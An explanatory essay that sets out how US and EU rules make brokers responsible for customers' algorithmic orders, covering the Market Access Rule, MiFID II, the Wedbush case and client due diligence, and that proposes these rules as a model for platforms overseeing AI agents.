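# Broker responsibility for customers' trading algorithms as a precedent for overseeing AI agents

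## How customers' algorithms reach the market, and why brokers were made responsible

In the United States and the European Union, a broker that lets customers send orders to an exchange through its own connection is responsible for those orders, including ones that a customer's software generates and no employee of the broker sees beforehand. The US duty comes mainly from Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in November 2010. The EU duty comes from Article 17(5) of MiFID II, the directive on financial markets, and RTS 6, a regulation that details the directive's requirements for algorithmic trading, both of which have applied since January 2018. This principle is a possible model for overseeing AI agents, because the firms that connect those agents to outside services are in a position somewhat like the broker's.

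ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the EU's financial markets regulator, treats trading as algorithmic if a computer determines any single parameter of an order: whether to place it, when, at what price, in what quantity, or how to manage it afterwards. The definition excludes software that only routes orders to a venue. It also excludes software that only alerts a trader to an opportunity, provided the trader does not then execute through an algorithm. Trading still counts as algorithmic if a human approves each order before it is sent, because the computer has set the order's terms. ESMA adds that professional trading without algorithms is now the exception.

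### The path of an order

US law requires national securities exchanges, such as the New York Stock Exchange, to refuse membership to any firm that is not a registered broker or dealer. Investors who are not members have to trade through one. In its fact sheet on the Market Access Rule, the SEC (2010) noted that brokers are subject both to federal securities law and to the rules of self-regulatory organisations, the exchanges and industry bodies that police their own members. An exchange that receives a ruinous order can therefore identify and discipline the member that sent it. Alternative trading systems (ATSs), which match buyers and sellers without being exchanges, may admit other subscribers, though most of their subscribers are also brokers.

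Every order a member sends carries its identifying code, called the market participant identifier. In ordinary brokerage, the customer gives an instruction by telephone or through a website. The broker's systems check it, choose a venue and send the order there under the broker's identifier. The venue matches it with an order on the other side and reports the trade to the broker, which then reports it to the customer.

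In two other arrangements, the customer does more of the work. With direct market access, the customer enters the order itself, usually by software, and the order passes through the broker's trading systems on its way to the venue. With sponsored access, the order goes to the venue without passing through the broker's systems, sometimes over equipment that an outside technology vendor supplies. The order still carries the broker's identifier. EU law calls both arrangements direct electronic access (DEA).

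Customers wanted to bypass their brokers' computers partly because going through them added delay. When the SEC (2010) published the final rule, it noted that some trading systems were already responding in under a millisecond. Customers also wanted to keep proprietary strategies confidential and pay lower commissions and fees. Brokers benefited too, because exchanges gave discounts to high-volume members, and a broker could qualify for lower prices by combining many customers' orders under one identifier. Neither side gained much commercially from slowing orders down to check them.

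### Unfiltered access before 2010

Under sponsored access, a broker could arrange for filters at the venue or at the technology vendor. Some brokers arranged none, a practice known in the market as "unfiltered" or "naked" access. The SEC was concerned that such a broker could be unaware of the trading under its own identifier and would have no means of controlling it. The SEC understood that other brokers relied only on the customer's assurance that the customer had suitable controls.

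Nobody had a firm count of how much trading this was. The SEC cited press reports that the research firm Aite Group estimated sponsored access at 50% of average daily volume in US equities and unfiltered access at 38%. A Nasdaq executive said sponsored access was more than 15% of that exchange's volume. Lime Brokerage, in a letter supporting action, estimated naked access at 10% to 38% of volume and thought it probably made up a much greater share of orders placed than of trades completed. The upper figures deserve some caution, but even Lime's low estimate is a tenth of stock market trading.

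Brokers were already legally responsible for all of this trading. The SEC traced that position to a New York Stock Exchange memorandum of 1989 and a 1998 notice from the brokers' self-regulatory body. The exchanges also admitted non-members as "sponsored participants" only if a member took responsibility for their trading. But brokers were mostly not required to keep the means of controlling it. When the SEC (2010) proposed its rule that January, it described the existing guidance from the two main self-regulatory bodies as primarily advisory. Nasdaq had just won approval for a stricter rule, but that rule covered only Nasdaq and its start date was later postponed. A broker could therefore be liable for every order under its name without seeing any of them, and much of the industry had evidently accepted this.

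In its proposal, the SEC warned that a customer might exceed its credit limit, that a malfunction or typing mistake might produce erroneous orders, and that trading might break SEC or exchange rules without anyone detecting it. It gave the example of a fast algorithm that places 1,000 orders a second and malfunctions, repeating an order for 300 shares at $20, worth $6,000. If nobody notices for two minutes, the algorithm sends 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

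The real incidents in the proposal were more of a mixture:

- In December 2005 a trader at Mizuho Securities in Japan meant to sell one share at 610,000 yen and instead offered 610,000 shares at one yen. Exchange rules did not allow the trade to be undone.
- In September 2008 a flood of erroneous orders from a single market participant drove Google's shares down by as much as 93%, and Nasdaq had to cancel numerous trades.
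- In September 2009 Southwest Securities announced a $6.3 million quarterly loss after another broker, trading through it, far exceeded its credit limits. The exchange had sent alerts during the day. Southwest's controls were too weak for it to respond in time, and the trading went on until the close.

Only the Southwest case is clearly about a firm that failed to control somebody else's orders. Mizuho's loss came from an order its own trader entered. The list is therefore weak evidence against naked access specifically. It better supports the SEC's later, wider claim that any order sent under a broker's identifier can do this kind of damage, whoever originates it.

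The SEC relied on that claim to settle the main dispute over the rule's scope. It received 47 comment letters, and nearly all supported the rule's aim. Some commenters wanted the rule to cover only unfiltered access and exempt ordinary brokerage. The SEC declined, and the rule covers every form of market access, including a broker's trading for its own account.

Other commenters, including several large banks, argued that exchanges were better placed to run some of the checks, since a check at the exchange would treat all incoming orders alike. The SEC agreed that brokers could use tools supplied by exchanges, but it kept the responsibility on the broker "in the first instance". *A Return to Modesty*, a summary of the rule by the law firm WilmerHale, explains that the broker must set a credit limit for each customer based on the customer's business, finances and trading patterns. This is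 a practical reason to keep the responsibility on the broker, because a single exchange knows little about a customer beyond the orders it receives.

The SEC's proposal had left out non-broker subscribers to alternative trading systems (ATSs) because their orders reached the venue without passing through any member firm. Commenters objected that the risk was the same. In the final rule, the SEC gave the duty to the broker that operates the ATS because it judged that broker "best positioned" to run the checks.

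The commissioners adopted the rule unanimously on November 3, 2010, and brokers had until July 14, 2011 to comply. The rule ended naked access by requiring brokers to apply automatic checks before an order reached the venue and, with narrow exceptions, to keep those checks under their own direct and exclusive control. In her *Opening Statement at the SEC Open Meeting*, SEC chairman Mary Schapiro (2010) spoke of brokers' "gatekeeper role" and the dangers of letting a customer in effect police itself. She compared unfiltered access to handing the car keys to an unlicensed friend and letting him drive off alone, whereas the new rule would require the broker to stay in the car and keep control of it.

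### What the flash crash had to do with it

The "flash crash" of May 6, 2010 happened between the proposal and the final rule. Two weeks later, Schapiro (2010) told a Senate subcommittee in *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge* that the Dow Jones Industrial Average was down about 3.9% by 2:42 p.m. on the day of the crash. It lost another 573 points in the next five minutes, bringing the day's fall to more than 9%, then regained 543 points in about a minute and a half.

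The SEC proposed the Market Access Rule more than three months before the crash, so the rule did not begin as a response to it. In her testimony, Schapiro listed the rule among the agency's ongoing initiatives, separately from the new ones, and told the senators that she expected the Commission to act on it by the summer. The Commission did not act until November, so the crash did not speed up the rule much, if at all.

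The cause of the crash also fits the rule poorly. The official report, by the staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, treated one very large sale as central. According to the passage reproduced in *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010), a mutual fund group began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion, at 2:32 p.m. Its algorithm was set to sell at a target of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time", so it sold faster when other traders reacted and volume rose. Press reports widely identified the seller as the asset manager Waddell & Reed, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010), though the official report did not name the seller and the company said that it had not intended to disrupt the market.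 CNNMoney also noted that the official report made no specific policy recommendations.

The Market Access Rule applies to securities, so it does not cover E-mini contracts, which are futures. Even a similar rule for futures might well have allowed the sale, because the seller intended it as a hedge for shares it already owned. Checks for mistyped orders or exhausted credit would not obviously have stopped such an order, although a price limit might have.

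Regulators did use the crash to argue for the rule. Schapiro told the Senate that it added urgency to proposals already under way, and the SEC's final release cited it as a "striking example" of how fast prices can move across many securities at once. Five days after the vote, in an announcement about a different reform, the SEC (2010) listed the new rule among the steps it had taken since May 6 to make a repeat less likely. The following February, the Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee, an expert panel set up by the two agencies, endorsed the rule in its *Recommendations Regarding Regulation of Trading in Equity Securities* (2011). The panel also urged the CFTC to place similar duties on futures brokers that sponsor algorithmic orders, and it questioned whether anyone should ever run a large-order algorithm that can keep selling far below the market price without a pause for human review.

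### The European route

EU legislators imposed the same duty as part of a general overhaul of financial market law. Article 17(5) of MiFID II applies to any investment firm that provides direct electronic access (DEA). The firm must assess whether each client is suitable, hold clients to preset trading and credit limits, and monitor their trading. It must also have controls against trading that could endanger the firm, create a disorderly market or amount to market abuse. The article prohibits DEA without such controls. The firm is responsible for ensuring that its clients comply with the directive and the venue's rules, and its written contract with each client must leave that responsibility with the firm.

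The directive still allows sponsored access but requires its controls to be at least equivalent to those on direct market access. Clients can therefore no longer skip the checks to gain speed, the advantage that had made naked sponsored access attractive.

RTS 6, formally the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), ties the duty to the broker's trading code, the European counterpart of the American identifier. A DEA provider remains responsible for whatever clients do under its code. It must comply with the regulation even if it does no algorithmic trading of its own, because its clients may trade that way. As in the United States, the provider role is restricted, and ESMA notes that only authorised investment firms and banks may offer DEA.

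The American rule is broader than MiFID II in one respect, because it applies a single set of duties to a broker's own orders, its ordinary customers' orders and those of customers with direct connections. MiFID II covers a firm's own algorithms in one paragraph and its clients' access in another.

### The model, and why it comes up for AI agents

Both regimes place the duty on the broker, as the firm that controls the connection to the market, whether the customer wrote the algorithm or bought it from a vendor. Regulators can act without first tracing the programmer, because the order carries the name of a licensed firm. That firm can refuse the customer or block the order, and it has a reason to ask what the customer's software does because it will bear the consequences. The broker remains responsible even when the customer is itself a regulated firm, although dividing the duties between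 the two firms is then more complicated.

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and take actions in outside systems on someone's behalf. An agent platform is a firm that runs other people's agents or connects them to the accounts and services they act on. Suppose a shopkeeper tells an agent to restock the shelves, and the agent orders through a platform that holds the shopkeeper's login to a wholesaler. If the agent orders ten thousand crates when the shop needs ten, the wholesaler receives a valid order with valid credentials, much as an exchange receives an order with a broker's identifier on it. The shopkeeper gave the instruction and another company trained the model, but the platform was the last firm that could have stopped the order.

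Some brokers have let customers' AI agents trade since 2026. When ESMA (2026) announced its briefing, it said it had included guidance on AI because of the extended use of AI in algorithmic trading. Unlike exchanges, however, most online services admit anyone with an account and do not require them to go through a licensed member.

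## Deciding who answers for an algorithm that belongs to someone else

US and EU law both hold brokers responsible for their customers' orders, but they differ on how much of the checking a broker may delegate and on what duties customers themselves have to regulators.

### The American answer: direct and exclusive control

The Market Access Rule requires financial and regulatory controls. Financial controls reject orders that would exceed a customer's credit limit or that look like mistakes because of their size, price or repetition. Regulatory controls deal with legal compliance, for example by blocking orders for securities that a customer may not trade and keeping unauthorised people off the system. Paragraph (d) of the rule (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011) places all of these controls under the broker's "direct and exclusive control".

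Several commenters asked what that phrase meant. The SEC explained in its final release that the broker's own staff must be able to monitor the controls in real time, and that nobody else may have the power to adjust them. If a hedge fund reaches its credit limit, for example, only the broker can raise it. The SEC reasoned that the broker should hold the controls itself because it takes on the immediate financial risk of every order and the duty to comply with the law.

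A broker can control its risk tools even if an outside company designs, builds and maintains them, or houses them at its own site. The company may change a setting, provided the broker directs that particular change. But the company has to be independent of the customer whose orders the tools will check, and the SEC said it would judge independence by the substance of the relationship. A company with no ownership tie to the customer is still not independent if the two have a material business relationship that could make the tools less effective.

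Some commenters objected to this independence requirement. One argued that a customer's own technology could be as effective as anyone else's. Another warned that the delay from an independent system "could destroy the business model" of certain arrangements. A third proposed that a broker buy its customer's system and disable the customer's control over it. The SEC accepted that some customers have sophisticated and effective technology for their own strategies, but it still barred brokers from relying on any tool that a customer or its affiliate designs, builds or maintains, because the customer would in effect be policing itself. A customer may add stricter checks, but the broker cannot count them towards its own duty.

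The people who wrote a strategy may well know best how it can go wrong. The SEC accepted losing some of that knowledge to get a check that does not depend on the customer's good faith or competence.

Staff of the SEC's trading and markets division answered practical questions about vendors in *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (April 2014). The Commission neither approved nor disapproved these staff views. The staff said that a broker must investigate an exchange's risk tools as it would any other vendor's, and must coordinate the tools if it uses a separate one at each of several exchanges. For example, if a customer has a limit of $10 million and trades on two exchanges, the broker could allow $5 million at each. Allowing $10 million at each would let the customer spend twice the intended limit.

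The staff suggested that a broker might check a vendor's independence by reviewing public information about ownership and business ties, following up anything suspicious, and asking both vendor and customer to certify that they are independent of each other. A bare assurance from either would not be enough. The staff did not rule out placing the broker's controls on equipment at the customer's premises, but said this would require rigorous assessment and continuing monitoring to ensure that the broker alone still controlled them. They also said a broker providing access to an affiliated broker may not simply let the affiliate control the checks.

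### The exception for customers that are brokers themselves

Brokers often reach an exchange through other brokers. A small firm may take orders from the public, send them through a larger firm that belongs to the exchange, and settle the trades through a third. The larger firm may see only one pooled account and be unable to tell which customer placed which order. It can check the total against a credit limit, but it cannot easily detect a customer trading with himself to create a false impression of demand.

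The SEC's January 2010 proposal made no allowance for this, though it asked for comments on the point. After hearing from the industry, the SEC added an exception. A broker with market access may allocate control over specific regulatory controls to a customer, under these conditions:

- The customer is itself a registered broker-dealer. The SEC staff added that it must not be trading for its own account.
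- The customer has better access to the person behind the order and that person's trading information, and can therefore apply the control more effectively.
- The broker investigates the customer thoroughly beforehand, and a written contract names each control that the customer will take over. The staff thought that brokers' existing clearing agreements were probably too vague for this.
- The broker keeps reviewing how well the customer performs, and corrects any weakness promptly, if necessary by ending the arrangement.

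A broker can never hand its financial controls to another firm. The exception that lets it hand over other controls fits tasks such as judging whether an investment is suitable for someone, blocking securities that a person may not trade, and looking for manipulation in individual accounts. If a broker hands over the search for manipulation, the SEC expects it to send the other firm reports of completed trades immediately, so that the other firm has trades to examine.

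Even then, the broker with market access remains fully responsible under the rule. Some commenters wanted it to be allowed to rely on the other broker's representations, and one suggested that it should have to act only on "obvious red flags". Another argued that a broker could not be expected to supervise people it had never dealt with. The SEC agreed that the other broker might know those people better and let that broker do some of the checking for this reason, but it did not let responsibility be transferred. It also said that a broker could not simply rely on another broker's assurance that suitable controls were in place.

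The New York Stock Exchange gave a more practical argument for leaving responsibility where it was. An exchange must be able to hold a specific party responsible for each order. The exchange said it would be impractical to establish the regulatory status of whoever was behind an order before deciding which firm to pursue.

Commenters feared that every broker in a chain would have to repeat the same checks. The SEC replied that the rule applies only to the broker with market access and does not require several layers of pre-trade controls on an order. A broker that enters orders solely through another broker is not covered by the rule, though it still has other duties.

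### The European answer: responsibility for the client's compliance

The EU rule reaches further into the customer's business. Article 17(5) of MiFID II requires a broker to ensure that its customers comply with the directive, including its requirements on algorithmic trading. The broker therefore has to care about how a customer runs its algorithm as well as the orders the algorithm produces.

According to ESMA (2026), an authorised investment firm that trades through a broker is directly responsible for its own algorithmic trading, and its own national regulator supervises it. The broker must still ensure that the firm complies. If the client is not an investment firm subject to MiFID II, the broker is solely responsible for the client's compliance, and the broker's regulator supervises how it meets that responsibility. ESMA adds that the broker therefore needs to be able to verify what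 such a client does.

The restriction on who may provide direct electronic access (DEA) keeps a supervised firm in this position. According to ESMA's *Authorisation as an investment firm under MiFID II to provide DEA* (2017), even a foreign firm licensed in a jurisdiction the EU treats as equivalent may not provide DEA to an EU venue.

The controls required by Article 20 of RTS 6, in the chapter on *Direct Electronic Access*, are similar to the American ones. A client's orders must pass through pre-trade controls that the broker sets. The broker may obtain these controls from a vendor or the venue, but it alone may set or change their limits, and it remains responsible for their effectiveness. They must also be "separate and distinct" from the client's own. ESMA states that clients trading by algorithm must set pre-trade controls too, and that these never relieve the broker of its duty. Some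 orders in Europe must therefore pass two sets of checks, whereas the SEC said it was not requiring such duplication. Article 20 also has no equivalent of the American exception for customers that are brokers.

Under separate ESMA guidance, a firm that trades with an algorithm it bought or outsourced is "fully and solely responsible" for complying with MiFID II and RTS 6. Where one firm generates orders with an algorithm and another executes them, ESMA regards the executing firm as also engaging in algorithmic trading. If both firms trade algorithmically, both have to comply. If only one is an investment firm under MiFID II, that firm is responsible, for example when the algorithm comes from a company outside the EU with no EU authorisation.

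ESMA expects contracts to state who will test the algorithm, monitor it and keep the records. A firm that outsources its trading technology should have access to data and test documents, and should be able to suspend the algorithm without the supplier's consent. Some firms cannot directly control every part of a third-party trading system. If such a firm cannot otherwise meet a technical requirement, ESMA allows it to rely on the supplier's contractual commitment to comply, but the firm remains ultimately responsible if the supplier breaks that commitment. The firm should also help set the pre-trade limits, since the supplier does not know how much risk the firm is willing to take.

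ESMA's briefing is not binding, and firms do not have to explain why they depart from it. The broker's basic duty comes from Article 17(5) and RTS 6, which are binding, but the finer points depend to some extent on the briefing. For instance, Article 17(5) does not distinguish between authorised and unauthorised clients, and the statement that a broker is "solely" responsible for unauthorised ones is ESMA's reading of the law. In *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, the law firm CMS advises firms to treat ESMA's briefing as a clear statement of what supervisors expect.

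### One faulty algorithm under both regimes

Suppose an unlicensed software company sells a trading algorithm to a small fund that is neither a registered broker in the United States nor an authorised investment firm in the EU. The fund runs the algorithm on its own servers and sends the orders through a broker's systems. Then a faulty update makes the algorithm send every order fifty times.

In the United States, the Market Access Rule requires the broker to have controls "reasonably designed" to reject orders that are too large or appear to be duplicates. If the broker had no such controls, or set the limit absurdly high, it broke the rule even though it did not write the algorithm and never saw the update. That wording leaves some room for a broker whose sensible controls missed an unusual fault, but fifty copies of the same order is not an unusual fault.

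The Market Access Rule imposes no duty on the software company or the fund, although other securities laws may impose duties on the fund. The software company owes the fund whatever the sales contract promises, and the fund owes the broker whatever their account agreement requires, which would normally include paying for the trades. The broker cannot allocate any of its controls to the fund, because the fund is not a registered broker.

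The algorithm might come with its own module for catching duplicate orders, but an American broker could not rely on that module because the fund controls it. The software company also might not count as independent, because it does business with the fund.

A European broker must run much the same checks on orders, and ESMA interprets the rules as also making it solely responsible for the fund's compliance. If a broker lets clients use third-party trading software, Article 22 of RTS 6 requires it to ensure that the software includes pre-trade controls equivalent to those in the regulation. The Market Access Rule has no equivalent requirement. The broker therefore has to get information about software it did not choose, from a company with which it may have no contract. Its obvious leverage is over the fund, since it can refuse access until the fund gets the necessary information from the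 software company. This makes vetting clients a larger job in Europe.

If an authorised investment firm took the fund's place, it would be "fully and solely responsible" for the algorithm it bought, but "solely" here means that it cannot shift the duty to the software company. The broker would still have to ensure that its client complied, so both firms would answer to regulators for the same faulty orders, possibly in two countries. In the United States, replacing the fund with a registered broker that traded for its own account would change less because, according to the SEC staff, the broker with market access could not allocate any controls to that customer.

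Neither the Market Access Rule nor Article 17(5) determines who ultimately bears the fund's losses. Depending on their contracts and ordinary civil law, the fund might sue the software company, or the broker might recover its own costs from the fund. A broker's terms could likewise make customers responsible for everything their AI agents do, but those terms would settle responsibility only between the broker and its customers, and the broker would still have its duty to its regulator.

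### Who would be the broker in an AI agent's chain?

An AI agent's action can involve more parties than an algorithmic trade does. The table uses the earlier example of a shopkeeper whose agent orders stock from a wholesaler through a platform that holds the shopkeeper's login.

| Role | Nearest counterpart in trading | Part in the example | Ability to prevent a bad order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Supplier of a component in the algorithm | Trained the AI model | Can change how the model behaves, but may not know which account it is acting on |
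| Agent builder | Company that sells the algorithm | Wrote the agent's instructions and connected its tools | Can build checks into the agent |
| Agent platform | Broker | Runs the agent and holds the login | Can refuse any action that passes through its systems |
| Connected service | Exchange | The wholesaler | Can reject the order, but may know little about what the shopkeeper intended |
| User | Fund | The shopkeeper | Can set limits and withdraw permission, but may not see each order in time |

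The platform looks most like the broker because the action passes through it and it can refuse the action. The model developer is a poor match, even though its model made the mistake. Trading rules do not hold the supplier of a component responsible, and ESMA takes the same approach to AI in trading algorithms, requiring the investment firm to be able to explain how AI affects its algorithms' decisions. The agent builder resembles the unlicensed software company. Its built-in checks may be good, but a platform that relied on them alone would be doing what the SEC forbade brokers to do.

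One firm may fill several of these roles. A platform that builds and runs its own agent on its own model resembles a broker using its own algorithm, and the Market Access Rule also covers a broker's own orders.

A simple way to find the broker's counterpart for an AI agent would be to ask whose credentials the agent uses to act. This works well in trading, where every order carries the broker's code. ESMA's *Disclosure of quality of execution when using direct electronic access* (2017) notes that MiFID II defines direct electronic access as an arrangement in which one party permits another to use its trading code. ESMA considers the party providing access to be the firm executing the orders.

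The test works for agents only when the platform acts under its own name. Suppose a travel platform books seats for thousands of users' agents through a single business account with an airline. The airline sees the platform's credentials on every booking, much as an exchange sees a broker's. The platform chose to share its access with those users, it can stop a booking, and the airline knows whom to call.

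The credentials test gives a different result in the shopkeeper's case. The wholesaler sees the shopkeeper's login, so the test makes the shopkeeper responsible. This happens because the lending is reversed: a broker lends its credentials to a customer, but the shopkeeper is a customer who lent credentials to the platform. Applying the test here would leave the shopkeeper to police the agent alone, which is close to the arrangement the SEC set out to end. It would also put no responsibility on the platform, which could have stopped the order for ten thousand crates.

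A better test is who can see an action before it takes effect, refuse it, and set limits that neither the agent nor its builder can change. This is essentially what "direct and exclusive control" means. The platform passes this test if it runs the agent or relays its requests. If it only lists agents for download and they run on users' own computers, it fails, and there may be no one in the broker's position between the user and the connected service.

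The better test can also produce two answers. Many online services let a user grant outside software limited permission without sharing a password. If the wholesaler issues such a permission, it may be able to cap the agent's spending or cancel the permission, while the platform can block the same order, so both can set binding limits. The platform may know that the shopkeeper asked for ten crates, and the wholesaler may know that the shop has never bought more than twenty. Similarly, one company may run an agent while another holds the logins and relays the agent's requests, and either could refuse to pass the order on.

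Financial regulators have rules for this sort of overlap. The SEC holds the broker with market access responsible but lets it allocate some checks to another registered broker that knows the customer better. ESMA holds both firms responsible if both are authorised and trade algorithmically. If only one is an investment firm, ESMA holds that firm responsible. These solutions depend on licences, and the shopkeeper's platform and wholesaler may have none. A rule for agents would have to identify the responsible firm by what it does. For example, the rule could make the firm that relays the agent's requests responsible. That firm could assign particular checks to the wholesaler by contract, but would remain answerable if those checks failed.

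## Admitting customers and knowing who is behind each order

A broker responsible for its customers' orders has to decide whose orders to accept. EU law lists what to investigate about each new client. US law is less specific about the investigation but requires the broker to approve the people who will use its connection.

### Checking a client before it trades

Under Article 22 of RTS 6, a broker must carry out due diligence on a prospective client before giving it direct electronic access (DEA). The regulation's chapter on *Direct Electronic Access* lists what the broker has to examine:

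- who owns and governs the client
- what types of trading strategy it plans to use
- how its systems, order checks and live monitoring work
- who within the client deals with errors
- how it has traded in the past
- how much trading and how many orders it expects
- whether it can pay what it will owe the broker
- its disciplinary history, where available

Some of these checks resemble those for any business account. The questions about strategy and volume are more specific to trading, and the broker can still use the answers after admitting the client. If a client said it would send 2,000 orders a day and then sends 200,000, the broker has reason to ask questions. Article 20 also requires the broker to use this investigation in setting the client's order limits, so a careless investigation is likely to produce bad limits.

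Article 23 requires the broker to reassess its clients' systems and controls every year, with more attention to riskier clients. The broker has to consider changes in a client's strategies, staff, ownership, finances and regulatory status, among other things. Software can change a lot in a year, but the broker must also be able to review a client's risk controls whenever necessary and to suspend a client that no longer meets its standards.

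The Market Access Rule contains no comparable checklist, but it requires controls "reasonably designed" to restrict access to people and accounts that the broker has approved in advance. Approving people as well as accounts matters because a trading firm may have one account and hundreds of traders. RTS 6 similarly requires the broker's systems to automatically block orders from individuals who operate algorithmic trading systems without authorisation to use DEA.

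### Tracing an order to its source

RTS 6 requires the broker to give a unique code to each client and to each of the client's trading desks and traders. The broker should therefore be able to trace a suspicious order to a particular desk or trader as well as to a company.

Other EU rules require an investment firm that reports a transaction to name the person or algorithm within the firm that made the investment decision. *Identification of person or computer algorithm responsible for the investment decision*, the copy of this rule kept by the FCA, Britain's financial regulator, requires a unique designation for each set of code or trading strategy. Under *Identification of the relevant parties*, trading venues also record which member submitted an order and which person or algorithm within that member made the decision. ESMA explains in its 2026 briefing that supervisors need to be able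 to link abusive or disorderly trading to a specific strategy, which is difficult when a firm runs several algorithms at once.

These algorithm codes mostly cover the firm's own software. The reporting rule, as reproduced in Better Regulation's *Identification of person or computer algorithm responsible for the investment decision*, applies only to decisions that a firm makes for itself or for a client who has given it discretion to trade. When a client's own software decides what to buy, the broker's report does not have to identify that software. For the broker's internal records, *Record keeping of transactions and order processing* similarly lists the client, anyone acting for the client, and the trader and algorithm responsible within the investment firm.

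*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/580* (2017) also requires venues to identify only the client for whom their member submitted the order, not everyone in a chain of clients. European records can therefore link an order to a client and, through the broker's codes, to a trader, without necessarily identifying the program that produced the order.

### When a client passes its access on

A client with DEA may want to let its own clients trade through the same connection. RTS 6 calls this sub-delegation. For example, a broker might give DEA to a small trading house, which then lets 200 of its clients use it to send orders.

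A broker may allow this on two conditions. Before granting access, it must ensure that the trading house has a due diligence framework at least equivalent to its own. It must also be able to tell the 200 streams of orders apart, although it does not have to know who is behind each one. For example, the broker might have to ask the trading house for the name of "client 57", but it could still block that client's orders without cutting off the other 199. Under Article 23, the broker must also take into account any existing client's plan to start sub-delegating.

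This arrangement lets the trading house keep its client list confidential, but the broker has to trust the trading house to check people properly. The labels are also much less useful if one person can get several.

In the United States, a firm that lets outsiders trade through its account may need to register as a broker. In January 2012 the SEC (2012) charged a Latvian trader, Igors Nagaicevs, and brought proceedings against four unregistered trading firms that had let him trade through their accounts. According to the SEC, he broke into other people's online brokerage accounts and used them to push share prices up or down, then traded the same shares at the distorted prices through the firms' accounts. He did this more than 150 times in 14 months, made more than $850,000 and caused more than $2 million in harm to customers of US brokers. A court later entered a default judgment against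 him.

Each of those trading firms was an identifiable account holder, but a broker could know which firm held the account without knowing that Nagaicevs was trading through it. Two firms that had let him trade were customers of Wedbush Securities.

### Thousands of traders behind a few accounts at Wedbush

Wedbush, a Los Angeles broker that had offered sponsored access since 2004, was consistently among the five largest firms by trading volume on Nasdaq. The SEC's final order against the firm (2014) covers the period from July 2011, when the Market Access Rule took effect, to at least January 2013. Wedbush then had about 50 sponsored access customers, which together traded an average of 10 billion shares a month. Several had hundreds or thousands of traders each. One of the largest was not registered as a broker in the United States, and thousands of foreign traders, whom the SEC called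 "essentially anonymous," used a single account.

When Wedbush opened an account, its staff collected identifying information and ran background checks on the customer firm's principals, but not on the other people the firm allowed to trade. Wedbush's written procedures required customers to provide information about their traders at the start and whenever it changed, and required Wedbush to verify it every year. In practice, Wedbush usually left large customers to keep their own lists of traders. Its staff did not typically speak to the traders or verify their names.

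Some customers and software suppliers used a one-page form to create a trader's account. Neither Wedbush nor its customers filled in the form's section for approving access. From September 2011, Wedbush staff occasionally obtained lists of traders and compared the names with US sanctions lists, but only after the traders had access.

Wedbush also lacked control of the trading platforms. About 80% of its sponsored access customers used platforms that they owned or leased from outside suppliers. Wedbush staff could view the settings that were supposed to block illegal orders, but customers could change some of them. Shortly before the rule took effect, Wedbush obtained emails in which many suppliers stated that Wedbush had direct and exclusive control of the settings. The statements were untrue, and Wedbush had no contracts with the suppliers that it could use to enforce them. In June 2012,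 suppliers demonstrated their platforms' controls with test orders, but they generally did not show the settings actually in use for particular customers, and customers could change the settings afterward.

One large customer used this freedom to send intermarket sweep orders, which Wedbush had not authorised it to use. These orders let a trader buy or sell immediately at one exchange, but the broker must ensure that matching orders go to any exchanges offering better prices. In April 2011 an exchange told Christina Fillhart, a senior vice president, that the customer was sending them. She told the platform's supplier to block them, but by November the supplier had enabled them again at the customer's request.

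Wedbush tried to allocate some of its duties to other registered brokers under the exception in the Market Access Rule. But its standard contract did not specify which controls the other brokers would take on, and Wedbush did not investigate whether those brokers could perform them. In some cases the other broker was the customer itself, trading its own money, so Wedbush was relying on the customer to monitor its own trading.

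The firm had many warnings:

- **February 2009:** Jeffrey Bell, the executive who ran the market access business, wrote to the SEC that sponsoring customers who were not brokers "requires the highest level of due diligence, oversight and controls".
- **2009 and 2010:** Nagaicevs traded through two of Wedbush's customers. Fillhart gave the SEC his identity in 2011.
- **February 2011 to September 2012:** Exchanges repeatedly reported suspected manipulation by traders in the account of one large customer.
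- **May 2011:** SEC examiners wrote to Bell that Wedbush relied too heavily on a customer to check its own short sales, which are sales of borrowed shares.
- **July 2011:** Nine days before the rule took effect, SEC staff met Bell and Fillhart and raised the need to identify the traders behind Wedbush's largest customer that was not a broker.
- **Late 2011:** Bell, Fillhart and another senior officer discussed the risks of the customer with thousands of anonymous traders. They kept it, but agreed not to accept new customers with similar business models.

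The late 2011 decision is particularly hard to excuse. The three officers thought this kind of customer was too risky to take on again, but they did not end the relationship until October 2012. The business was the most profitable at Wedbush's parent company, and Bell's and Fillhart's bonuses depended partly on its profits.

The SEC (2014) announced charges against Wedbush, Bell and Fillhart that June. It alleged that Bell should have known the firm's controls did not comply with the rule, and that Fillhart had not done enough after exchanges asked her about possible violations. In the charging document, the SEC (2014) alleged that customers traded 30 billion shares a month and that one firm had more than 10,000 traders. The final order reduced the volume to 10 billion and omitted the trader count, so the 10 billion figure is safer to use.

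In November 2014, Wedbush settled, admitting wrongdoing, paying a penalty of about $2.44 million and agreeing to hire an independent consultant. Many settlements with regulators contain no admission, so this one is unusually good evidence. Wedbush admitted that it had no controls to keep out individual traders it had not approved, and that customers could change some of its regulatory settings. Bell and Fillhart neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings. They agreed to pay more than $85,000 between them, according to the SEC (2014) announcement. In a separate order, the SEC (2014) set Bell's share at $25,000 in profits to be returned, a $25,000 penalty and interest.

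Wedbush's admission process failed at the approval of individual traders. Wedbush checked the people who ran its customer firms and then relied on them to vouch for everyone else. It would not have learned who was trading by checking those principals more thoroughly.

Wedbush's system for telling traders apart also had flaws. Most traders had one identification code, but some had several. If a customer disabled a trader's access, Wedbush had no way to stop that trader from getting a new code through the same customer or another. A broker following the European rule on sub-delegation could have the same problem if it never learned who was behind the codes.

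### The same steps for an agent platform

An agent platform would first need to know which person or firm is behind an agent. How much the platform should check could depend on what the agent can do. An email address may be enough for an agent that only reads public web pages. If an agent can spend a company's money, the platform should also verify that the person setting it up has authority to act for the company.

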